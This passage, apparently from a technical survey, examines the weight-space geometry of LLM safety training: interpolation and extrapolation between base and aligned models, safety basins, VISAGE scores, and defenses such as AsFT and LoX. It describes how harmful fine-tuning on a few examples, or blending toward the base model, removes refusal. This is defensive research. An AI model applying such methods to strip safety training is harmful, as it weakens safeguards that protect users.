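Jain and colleagues computed σᵢ(vᵢ · a) in the last block of their model to measure how strongly ΔW, the weight change from safety training, acts on an activation a along each singular direction. The values were large along a few directions for unsafe requests and close to zero for safe ones. This is the main reason to expect interpolation to change refusal without much effect on ordinary answers. It also suggests that jailbreaks succeed because ΔW hardly affects them, since the successful ones produced activations like those of safe requests.

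They also report that the output directions of ΔW lie mostly outside the space of outputs that W can produce, so that safety training adds something new to unsafe activations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because W turns 192 numbers into 768. Its outputs therefore fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and a random direction would have about 87% of its length outside them. A comparison with ordinary instruction training gives the result some support, since that training changed the weights in directions much less separate from the existing outputs.

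### Scaling the change up and down

If ΔW really acts on unsafe requests, then scaling it should strengthen or weaken refusal and leave safe requests alone. Jain and colleagues tested this at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then in steps of 0.1 up to 1.5. Inside the network, most measurements went the way they predicted:

- The activations for safe and unsafe requests moved further apart as α rose.
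- The spread of the unsafe activations became concentrated in a single direction, while the spread of the safe ones stayed about the same.
- The output became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones.

Sensitivity increases on safe inputs, so the change is not entirely confined to unsafe requests, even if accuracy on safe ones holds up.

Going past α = 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss of performance on safe requests. The DPO and unlearning models showed no comparable improvement with so little loss. The supervised model's improvement is a little surprising, because ΔW has little effect on successful jailbreaks. Supervised training may have moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough, so that scaling up the change made a small effect on some jailbreaks large enough to matter.

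Jain and colleagues also interpolated between models that had received different kinds of safety training, and found them linearly connected. Along the path from the supervised model to the unlearning model, jailbreak success fell slowly and accuracy on safe requests held steady. Both endpoints refuse, and there was no sign of a collapse between them. The test is limited, though, because two of the three jailbreaks succeed more than 96% of the time against every model in the table above. Only the attack that pairs a safe task with an unsafe one could show much of a trend.

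For a real language model, they moved from Llama-2 7B to Llama-2 7B chat by raising α in steps of 0.1, again up to 1.5. Each short prompt combined a task and an object, such as "write" and "story" or "steal" and "money". For each prompt, they took the distance of its activation from the average unsafe activation and subtracted its distance from the average safe one. The gap between safe and unsafe prompts on this measure grew as α rose.

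They did not report refusal rates for these blends, but Peng and colleagues measured them for the same pair of models. Internal separation kept growing up to the chat model and beyond, while refusal leveled off before α reached 1. Both results would make sense if the model refuses once the separation passes some threshold, but neither experiment tested that. The Llama weight difference also includes instruction training as well as safety training.

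### Gemma, Qwen and the "safety floor"

Blending an aligned model with its base can undo some of the overconfidence that alignment training often causes. Researchers blended the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The base model scored 42.4% with a calibration error of 0.024, and the instruction-tuned model scored 39.8% with an error of 0.533. The blend at α = 0.4 scored 44.2%, higher than either model, with an error of 0.221.

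Safety was then tested on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with ToxiGen and WMDP. ToxiGen measures whether a model produces toxic text, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so a higher score means the model has more of it.

| α | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
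| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The Gemma blend with the best accuracy on MMLU-Pro, at α = 0.4, scores the same as the base model on ToxiGen. Most of the safety gain comes in the last tenth of the path, between α = 0.9 and α = 1, where Gemma gains 28.2 of its 43.2 points. Qwen gains nothing before α = 0.9 and 24.7 points after it.

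This is close to the opposite of the flat stretch near LLaMA2-7B-chat. The tests differ, since a model can refuse AdvBench requests and still write something toxic when a prompt steers it that way. Part of the jump may also come from how the models were tested. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about format and length, linear blends of Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.3%, 27.0%, 50.1% and 32.7% at α = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A slightly different averaging rule, which gives very similar results on most other tests, scored 40.7%, 44.9%, 51.4% and 53.4%. The zigzag in the first series looks more like a change in test settings than a property of the models. If the settings also differed between the blends and the released instruction-tuned models, for example because of a missing chat template, that could have produced a cliff at α = 1.

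The researchers were not worried by the loss of safety. They argue that the base model is a "safety floor", meaning that any blend of it with the safety-trained version is at least as safe as the base model alone. Since the base model is already public, merging adds no new risk in their view.

Publishing a blend gives a determined attacker little when both endpoints are public, because anyone can make the blend in a few minutes. But that argument doesn't help a company decide whether to replace its aligned model with a blend. Its users would go from a model that scores 86.4 on ToxiGen to one that scores 58 or lower, whether or not a worse model is available elsewhere.

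Availability doesn't guarantee that every blend is at least as safe as the base model, and the table includes counterexamples. Every Qwen blend scores below the base model on ToxiGen, and most score above it on WMDP. These differences are too small to show that the blends are much more dangerous.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a base model often follows instructions poorly, which makes it unhelpful to attackers as well as everyone else. It may continue a harmful request with more questions or drift off topic. The OLMo 3 7B base model mentioned earlier gave unsafe answers to fewer than half of the harmful requests, though it had no refusal training. A blend may refuse less than the aligned model while following instructions much better than the base model.

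Suppose a base model attempts 90% of harmful requests and gives useful help in 20% of those attempts, so it helps with 18% of requests. A blend that attempts 60% and gives useful help in 70% of those attempts would help with 42%, even though it refuses more often than the base model.

These numbers are invented, but a real blend shows the same pattern in ability. The linear Gemma blend at α = 0.8 scored 67.7% on IFEval, against 19.4% for the base model and 77.1% for the instruction-tuned one. On the hardest competition problems in MATH, the scores were 51.9%, 16.3% and 55.8%, in the same order. The blend has most of the aligned model's ability and much less of its safety on ToxiGen. WMDP doesn't show whether the blend would also help more with harmful requests than the base model would, because answering a multiple-choice question involves neither refusing nor carrying out a request. Measuring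 that would require giving the models harmful requests and scoring how useful their answers are.

### Past the aligned model

If moving from α = 0 to α = 1 makes a model better aligned, moving past α = 1 might improve it further. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2024) turns this idea into a method called ExPO. In ExPO, α = 0 is a model that has already had supervised instruction training, rather than a base model, and α = 1 is the same model after preference training.

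Let R(θ) be a score for how well a model matches human preferences, and let Δ be the weight difference. For small changes, the score is roughly linear:

R(θ₀ + αΔ) ≈ R(θ₀) + α ∇R(θ₀) · Δ.

Setting α = 1 shows that ∇R(θ₀) · Δ is about R(θ₁) − R(θ₀), which is positive if preference training worked. The score should therefore keep rising when α goes above 1. As a check, Zheng and colleagues interpolated between θ₀ and θ₁ for several open models, and the scores from two reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) rose steadily with α.

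The approximation needs a small Δ, and preference training moves the weights very little. For Zephyr-7B, the distance from the supervised model to the DPO model was 0.0357, while the distance from the base model to the supervised model was 0.9882, about 28 times as far.

In their main experiment, they stopped Zephyr's DPO training early and extrapolated from that checkpoint. The win rate in the table below is the share of answers that a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. The "linear prediction" column comes from applying the formula above to the reported rewards, starting from the supervised model's reward of 3.42.

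| DPO training completed | Best α | Reward at α = 1 | Linear prediction at best α | Measured reward at best α | Win rate, α = 1 → best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 3.97 | 8.4 | 6.57 | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 4.70 | 7.9 | 6.95 | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 5.77 | 6.9 | 6.75 | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 6.16 | 7.0 | 6.52 | 17.3% → 20.2% |

Extrapolation helped every time, and after it the model with 20% of the training outperformed the fully trained one. The linear formula gets the direction of the change right but overestimates the improvement, especially over long distances. It also predicts that improvement continues forever, so it can't be used to decide where to stop. Too large an α led to gibberish or answers that never ended, so Zheng and colleagues chose α by scoring the results with a reward model.

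ExPO also improved the win rates of twelve finished open models, ranging from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, by up to 4.5 points. The best α was between 1.1 and 1.5.

Extrapolation amplifies whatever the weight difference contains, including things the developer didn't want. When Zheng and colleagues used training data biased towards long answers, 10% of the training gave a reward of 4.62, and extrapolation raised it only to 4.69. With a random 10% of the data, extrapolation raised the reward from 3.59 to 5.82.

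The method also fails on the line from base to aligned model. Extrapolating from Mistral-7B through its instruction-tuned version lowered the rewards. Gemma-3-12B's IFEval score fell from 75.4% at α = 1.1 to 58.8% at 1.5 and 10.4% at 2. Distance probably explains part of this, since going to α = 1.5 on the line from Zephyr's base model to its DPO model would move the weights about 46 times as far as ExPO's best step beyond the fully trained model.

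Zheng and colleagues did not measure safety. Their rewards and win rates come from general instructions, and their other benchmarks test conversation, knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. A higher preference score could go with more refusal or less, depending on what the preference data rewarded. They say that models need further safety training before deployment.

The closest evidence on safety is still the 3-million-parameter model of Jain and colleagues. There, similarly, extrapolation helped the version with the weakest safety training and did little for the others. If that holds for large language models, going past α = 1 would be most useful where safety training stopped too early.

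## How far an aligned model can move before it stops refusing

LLaMA2-7B-chat still refused after a short move towards its base model, but that is only one direction in a weight space with 7 billion dimensions. Peng and colleagues also moved aligned models in random directions and towards fine-tuned versions of themselves. Around each model they found a region where refusal stays near its original level, which they called the safety basin. Its size depends heavily on the direction, since refusal fails only after very large random changes to the weights, but a tiny change from harmful fine-tuning can remove it.

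### Random directions, lines and planes

A safety landscape plots a model's ASR against the position of its weights. To map the surroundings of one model, Peng and colleagues draw a random number for every parameter from a normal distribution. Call this list v. They rescale it layer by layer:

v̂ᵢ = (vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

Here θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i, and the double bars for length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The attack success rate (ASR) is then measured for the model θ + r·v̂ at a series of step sizes r from −0.5 to 0.5.

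The rescaling makes each layer move by a fraction r of its own length. At r = 0.1, a layer of length 50 moves by 5 and a layer of length 2 moves by 0.2. Without rescaling, the same noise could severely disrupt a layer with small weights and hardly affect one with large weights. Differences between two models' basins would then partly reflect differences in the size of their weights.

For a line from the aligned model to a fine-tuned model, the direction is the difference between their weights, and the landscape is the interpolation path from α = 0 (the aligned model) to α = 1 (the fine-tuned model).

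A plane can include two fine-tuned versions of the same aligned model. Let d₁ and d₂ be their weight differences from the original. Peng and colleagues use d₁ as the first axis. Because d₂ is usually not at right angles to d₁, they make the second axis by subtracting from d₂ the part that lies along d₁, then scaling the remainder to the length of d₁. If d₁ = (2, 0) and d₂ = (1, 1), the remainder is (0, 1) and the second axis is (0, 2). The first fine-tuned model is at the end of the first axis, and the second is at (1, 1), halfway along each axis.

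This correction is unnecessary for two random directions, because they are already almost perpendicular in a space this large. Peng and colleagues give the expected absolute value of the cosine similarity between two such directions as √(2/(πn)) for n parameters, which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion.

### A flat region with a steep edge

Peng and colleagues mapped Vicuna-7B-v1.5, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, LLaMA3-8B-instruct and LLaMA2-7B-chat. In all four, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to its original level for small r, then rose so abruptly that they compare the edge of the basin to a step function. The basin's width and depth varied between models, and it was wider in LLaMA2-13B-chat than in the 7B version.

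The basin can also be lopsided. At r = −0.25 along one random direction, LLaMA2-7B-chat still solved a word problem correctly, but it began writing a guide to creating computer viruses when asked for one. At r = 0.25, it refused the virus request but gave a confused answer to the word problem. At −0.5 and 0.5, it produced gibberish for both prompts. These are single responses, but they suggest that refusal can fail before or after other abilities, depending on which way the model moves along the same line.

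Peng and colleagues then tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on three subjects from MMLU (algebra, US history and US foreign policy) along one random direction. Scores changed gradually, without a flat region or a sudden drop. The algebra score peaked at r = 0.2 rather than at the original model. They conclude that the basin shape is specific to safety.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as safety in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B Mistral model. They attribute the disagreement to different scoring methods. They say Peng and colleagues measured ability by the probabilities the model gives to answers, which change smoothly with the weights. Chen and colleagues instead had the models write answers and marked each one right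 or wrong, which is closer to how researchers score refusal.

On this measure, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score stayed at 0.86 or above as the noise on each weight rose to 0.002, then fell to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. With a probability-based score, the same model's curve was smooth. At least part of the contrast between safety and ability therefore comes from comparing a yes-or-no measure with a continuous one.

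### Fine-tuning out of the basin

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, updating all the weights for five passes through the data. These are the ASRs on all 520 AdvBench requests:

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

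Ten examples do most of the damage. On the smaller set of 80 requests, both models reached 100% after 100 examples.

Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones prevented almost all of the loss of refusal. After ten passes through the mixture, twice as many as before, the attack success rate was 0.2% for LLaMA2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. Peng and colleagues plotted the plane containing the original LLaMA2 model, the harmful fine-tune and the mixed fine-tune. The mixed fine-tune was inside the safety basin, but the harmful one was outside it.

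The conclusion that a model remains safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it within the basin is close to true by definition, because the basin is the region where the model refuses. It doesn't explain why the safe examples kept the model there. A simpler explanation is that half of the training data taught the model to respond safely.

The proportion of safe data matters too. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of LLaMA-2-7B for safety and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 63%. Adding three safe examples lowered this only to 57%.

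### The path of training and the straight line

To show how LLaMA2 left the basin, Peng and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of the five passes through the 100 harmful examples. They projected these checkpoints onto the straight line from the aligned model θ₀ to the final fine-tuned one. With d for the weight difference between those two models, checkpoint θₖ lands at

α = (θₖ − θ₀) · d / ‖d‖².

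The aligned model always projects to 0 and the final fine-tuned model to 1. Between them, each pass of fine-tuning moved the projected point further from the aligned model, until it left the basin in which the model still refuses.

A random line would have shown almost nothing, because training moves the weights within a small set of directions that a random direction hardly overlaps. But even on this line, a checkpoint's projection is a different model from the checkpoint. Suppose that training starts at (0, 0), passes through (1, 0) and ends at (2, 2). The checkpoint at (1, 0) projects to α = 0.25, where the blended model is (0.5, 0.5). If refusal fails once the second parameter exceeds 0.4, the blend has stopped refusing but the checkpoint hasn't. The reverse can also happen. The landscape therefore shows the safety of the blends, and finding out when refusal failed during training requires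 testing the checkpoints themselves.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse why the path bends. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t·g + ½t²·Hg.

The first term moves the model in a straight line, and the second bends the path as the gradient changes. Even if the gradient g has no component in the directions that matter for safety, Hg may have one, and movement in those directions then grows with t². Near the aligned model, the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the length of a short training run therefore multiplies the loss of safety by 16.

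The proof assumes that the aligned model starts at an optimum for safe behaviour and that the curvature pushes it towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure this curvature effect in a language model because it would take too much computation. Their result shows that fine-tuning that looks harmless at first can become harmful, but it does not estimate how far a typical path strays from the line.

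### VISAGE, a score for the basin

Peng and colleagues summarise a random landscape in one number, VISAGE. It is the average safety margin of the perturbed models:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR), for r drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

The score is the mean over three random directions. A score of 100 would mean that the model refuses everything throughout the range.

Suppose the ASR at r = −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 is 100%, 60%, 0%, 0% and 100%. The margins are 0, 40, 100, 100 and 0, so the score is 48.

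The published formula has a condition that ASR must be below its maximum. Read literally, this drops the two points at 100% and raises the score to 80. The score would also not reflect width, since a basin whose ASR jumps straight from 0% to 100% would score 100 however narrow it was. The written description refers to all the sampled models, which suggests an average without exclusions. Anyone who reuses the score should say which version they computed.

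VISAGE is meant to predict how vulnerable a model is to fine-tuning before anyone fine-tunes it. The evidence is that LLaMA2 scored higher than Vicuna (85.32 versus 73.26) and had a lower ASR after both were fine-tuned on the same amount of harmful data. With only two models, a score unrelated to vulnerability would get the order right half the time. LLaMA2 also had the lower ASR before fine-tuning, so that simpler measure predicts the same order.

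The differences to be predicted are also small. On the 520 requests, Vicuna's ASR was higher by 4.0, 3.8 and 1.3 percentage points after 10, 50 and 100 examples. Treating the two models' responses as independent gives 95% margins of error of about ±4.1, ±3.3 and ±2.4 points. Including variation between training runs would widen these margins. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that changing only the random seed or the number of passes through the data could substantially alter measured harmfulness.

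The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation:

| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | LLaMA2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 |
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | none supplied | 81.10 | 90.40 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 85.66 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 56.13 | 80.18 |
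| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 |

Removing the prompt lowers the first Mistral version's VISAGE score by 53 points. This model scores far below Vicuna-7B-v1.5 without a prompt but above it with LLaMA2's prompt. A VISAGE score therefore applies to a model together with its prompt. Peng and colleagues say that LLaMA2's prompt improves safety in every model, but that prompt lowers the scores of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.3.

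Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 77.37 with its default prompt in this table but 73.26 in the fine-tuning comparison. LLaMA2 leads it by 8 points with the first score and 12 with the second. Vicuna's two scores might differ because they were computed with different random directions. If so, three directions are too few for Vicuna, although they gave a stable average for LLaMA2-7B-chat, the model Peng and colleagues used to choose that number.

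*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps the range of −0.5 to 0.5 and applies the score to fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses 100 random directions, which should make the average much steadier. However, it calibrates the range for each model. A narrower range leaves out the models furthest from the centre, which tends to raise the score, so scores computed over different ranges are not comparable.

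### Along and across the alignment direction

The length of an update is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried to tell harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones using only the weights of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report the probability that a harmful fine-tune scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over the four models, this probability was 0.64 to 0.74 across four test settings when the score was the update's length, and 0.91 to 1.00 when the score compared the update's direction with those of known fine-tunes.

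In one of these settings, the two fine-tunes in each pair used the same prompts in the same order and differed only in their responses to harmful requests, which taught one model to comply and the other to refuse. Length gave 0.74 and direction gave 0.99, so the direction reflects how the model learned to respond to the requests, not just its exposure to them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared two directions from an aligned model. The first is the alignment direction, which is the weight difference between the base and aligned versions. The second is the direction of a harmful fine-tune. They measured how far the model could move along each before it became unsafe, in relative units:

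| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the resulting shape a narrow safety basin. In their definition, it consists of the points

θ + a·d_aligned + b·d_harm

at which ASR stays below a chosen threshold, with |a| ≤ ε₁, |b| ≤ ε₂ and ε₁ much larger than ε₂. It is a corridor, long in the alignment direction and short in the harmful one. The corridor does end, since far enough back along it is the base model. Where it ends may also depend on the test. The earlier blends of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B had lost most of their ToxiGen gains by the time they were a tenth of the way back to base.

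The table supports the claim that some directions orthogonal to the alignment direction are dangerous, and that harmful fine-tuning moves the model along them. Yang and colleagues go further and say that movement orthogonal to the alignment direction rapidly destroys safety. That can't be true in general, because almost all random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions are nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, and refusal survived large moves along the ones Peng and colleagues tested.

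Their cosine similarities are also inconclusive. For Llama-2-7B, the similarity with the alignment direction averaged 0.00063 for harmful fine-tunes and 0.0085 for random directions. They take this as a sign that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to the alignment direction. But the formula given earlier predicts about 0.00001 for two random directions in a model of this size, so the harmful updates are less orthogonal than random directions should be. The reported random figure is about 900 times higher than predicted and more typical of a space with 9,000 dimensions, so it needs an explanation before it can serve as a baseline.

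AsFT, the training method that Yang and colleagues built on the idea, works well in their tests. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

total loss = task loss + λ‖Δ⊥‖²

where Δ⊥ is the part of the update orthogonal to the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples of which 10% were harmful. The share of unsafe responses to harmful requests was 17.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was 84.3% both times.

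A control experiment for AsFT penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, and unsafe responses stayed high. This supports the corridor less than it appears to, because the two penalties also differ in how much they restrict the update. If the alignment direction is a single direction, penalising it leaves the rest of the update free, while penalising everything else restricts nearly all of it. AsFT may therefore work partly by keeping the model close to where it started. A baseline called Lisa also limits how far the weights drift, but it did worse than AsFT on the same task, with 16.8% unsafe responses. That suggests direction matters, but a plain penalty on total distance, tuned to the same task accuracy, would be a cleaner comparison.

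LoX gives separate evidence that the alignment direction is special. Perin and colleagues took the weight difference between LLaMA-2-7B and their own safety-trained version and found its six strongest singular directions in each weight matrix. They multiplied the part of the difference along these directions by 2.25 and left the rest unchanged. They then fine-tuned this extrapolated model and the original aligned model on the same data. Extrapolation lowered ASR after fine-tuning from 63% to 9% for the 100 harmful examples, and from 52% to 7% for Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. For examples that teach the model a new, fully obedient identity, it lowered ASR only from 84.3% to 42.3%.

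Perin and colleagues conclude from plots of attack success rate (ASR) around the two models that the aligned model was in a narrow valley and that extrapolation moved it to a flatter region. Extrapolating further thus seems to increase how far the weights can move before the model stops refusing, at least for this model.

### Typical and worst directions

Chen and colleagues compared random directions with the most damaging one they could find. For the random case, which represents typical behavior, they added independent noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter, without rescaling by layer. For the worst case, they used gradient steps to search for a direction of the same length that did as much damage as possible. They saw no basin along the worst direction. In all three models, every ability they tested had collapsed by the smallest step plotted.

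Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The researchers extended the lines from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three fine-tuned versions:

- Towards the developer's own long-context version, the landscape looked much like a random one.
- Towards a fine-tune on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the basin was narrower.
- Towards a model trained for ten steps to comply with AdvBench requests, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

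Noise of size σ on each of n parameters has a total length of about σ√n. For σ = 0.003 and 7 billion parameters this is 251, which Chen and colleagues take as the size of the typical-case safety basin. They compare it with the distances that training actually covers:

| From Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to | Distance |
|---|---|
| Edge of the typical-case basin | 251 |
| Long-context version | 152 |
| Base version | 26 |
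| Alpaca fine-tune, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Alpaca fine-tune, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Harmful AdvBench fine-tune | 0.071 |

By this measure, all five models are inside the basin. One of them is a base model without the safety training, and another was trained to comply with harmful requests and lies less than a three-thousandth of the basin's radius from its center. So a radius measured in random directions doesn't guarantee that every model within it refuses.

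A random perturbation spreads its length over every dimension, so one of length 251 typically moves the model only about 0.003, or σ, along any one direction chosen in advance. The AdvBench fine-tune is only 0.071 long, but all of that length is in a single direction, so it moves the model about 24 times as far in that direction as the random perturbation does. If damage grows with the square of the distance, as it does close to the aligned model, the fine-tune's movement in that direction does more than 500 times as much damage as the random perturbation's.

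The same holds if safety depends on many directions. Springer and colleagues prove that a random move in n dimensions puts only about k/n of its squared length into any fixed set of k directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 7 billion, the random move of length 251 has a component of about 0.095 within them. A fine-tune that moved only within those directions could match that with a total length of 0.095. Springer and colleagues present the random case as a null model that real fine-tuning violates, because gradients follow the training task.

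Even a larger sample of random directions can miss a harmful one. Chen and colleagues estimate with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety on AdvBench unchanged at a noise level they give as 0.01. A harmful direction can be among the rest, or be so rare that no practical sample would include it.

They do, however, derive a bound that holds for every direction, including the worst. Let p be the average safety score of the aligned model under random noise of size σ, where 1 means that every response is safe. Let D be the distance to a fine-tuned model, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The average score of the fine-tuned model under the same noise is at least

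Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).

The ratio D/σ is the one that explained the AdvBench result. It compares the length of the fine-tune with how far the noise typically reaches in the same direction. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the bound gives:

| Distance D | Guaranteed safety score |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.071 | practically 0% |

Chen and colleagues list 0.01 as the radius of the guaranteed region, which is high given the third row. They report in an appendix that they used σ = 0.03 here, not 0.003. Even with that value, the guarantee for the AdvBench fine-tune would be only 14%.

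The bound also applies to blends, because the model at α is αD away from the aligned one. On the line to the AdvBench fine-tune, it guarantees a score above one half only up to α = 0.05. Refusal may continue to much larger α, since the bound allows for the worst possible direction. The bound covers only the average over noisy copies of a model, so a company that wanted the guarantee would have to add random noise to the weights it deploys.

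A wide typical-case basin may still reduce forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained two 127-million-parameter GPT-2 models, one of them with noise added to the weights at each step, which widened its basin. After both were fine-tuned on Alpaca, the loss on their original training text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the standard model and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the one trained with noise. Neither model had safety training, so the experiment measured how much they forgot about ordinary text, not whether they would refuse.

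## Why refusal can fail while other abilities survive

One fine-tune in the previous section moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's weights by only 0.071 and removed its refusal, while its mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Part of the explanation may be that refusing is a yes-or-no outcome, so a modest internal change can switch a large share of requests from refused to answered at about the same time.

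### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever a number called the margin is positive. The margin could be the log-probability of opening with a refusal minus the log-probability of opening with an answer. Assume that margins are normally distributed across requests with a standard deviation of 1, and that their mean falls linearly from 4 in the aligned model (α = 0) to −4 in the fine-tuned one (α = 1). The refusal rate is then Φ(4 − 8α), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a standard deviation of 4.

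| α | Mean margin | Refusal, standard deviation 1 | Refusal, standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99.997% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 98% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | −2 | 2% | 31% |
| 1 | −4 | 0.003% | 16% |

The mean moves at the same constant rate in both cases. Refusal collapses in the middle of the line only when the requests' margins are close together compared with how far the mean moves. Where it collapses depends on the two models' mean margins. If the fine-tuned model's mean were −1 instead of −4, the mean would cross zero at α = 0.8.

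Suppose the margins for another ability, such as arithmetic, fall from a mean of 4 to a mean of 3 over the same line. Its success rate drops from 99.997% to 99.87%, a change no ordinary benchmark would detect. This ability also loses some margin, but it starts far enough from the boundary that few cases cross it.

The illustration assumes that the mean changes linearly with α, that the spread stays constant, and that the sign of the margin determines whether the model refuses. A refusal curve can't test these assumptions, because it depends only on the mean divided by the spread. Testing them would require measuring every request's margin at each α. If the mean jumped, the spread widened, or the model refused requests with negative margins, the illustration would be wrong for that pair of models. In the simplest version, every request loses the same amount of margin, so the requests that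 started closest to the boundary should be the first that the model stops refusing. Measurements of the internals of fine-tuned models are evidence against this version.

### Harmfulness stays readable

A fine-tuned model might also stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained on five ordinary datasets: the instruction sets Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, the math problems of GSM8K, and medical exam questions. In 120 of the runs they used LoRA on 1,600 examples, and in the other 18 they updated all the weights.

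They counted refusal as weakened if fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while fine-tuning on GSM8K weakened it in only one model, OLMo-2-13B. A fine-tuned Ministral-8B answered 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning.

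Cao and colleagues examined the models' hidden states with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and predicts "harmful" if the sum is above a threshold. They fitted the probes to each aligned model with 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to 288 other requests of each kind in every fine-tuned version. Keeping the probes unchanged tests whether the information about harmfulness is still in the same form after fine-tuning, whereas refitting them to each version would show only that it is still somewhere in the hidden state.

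They read the hidden state at two positions. One is the last token of the user's request. The other is the last token of the chat template, the text that follows the request and hands the turn to the assistant. The model computes the first token of its answer there. At each position, the separation between the two kinds of request is

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation.

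Retention is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the aligned model, so 1 means no change. The medians were:

| Probe | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Fitted again to each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, on requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
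| Frozen, for length instead of harmfulness | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

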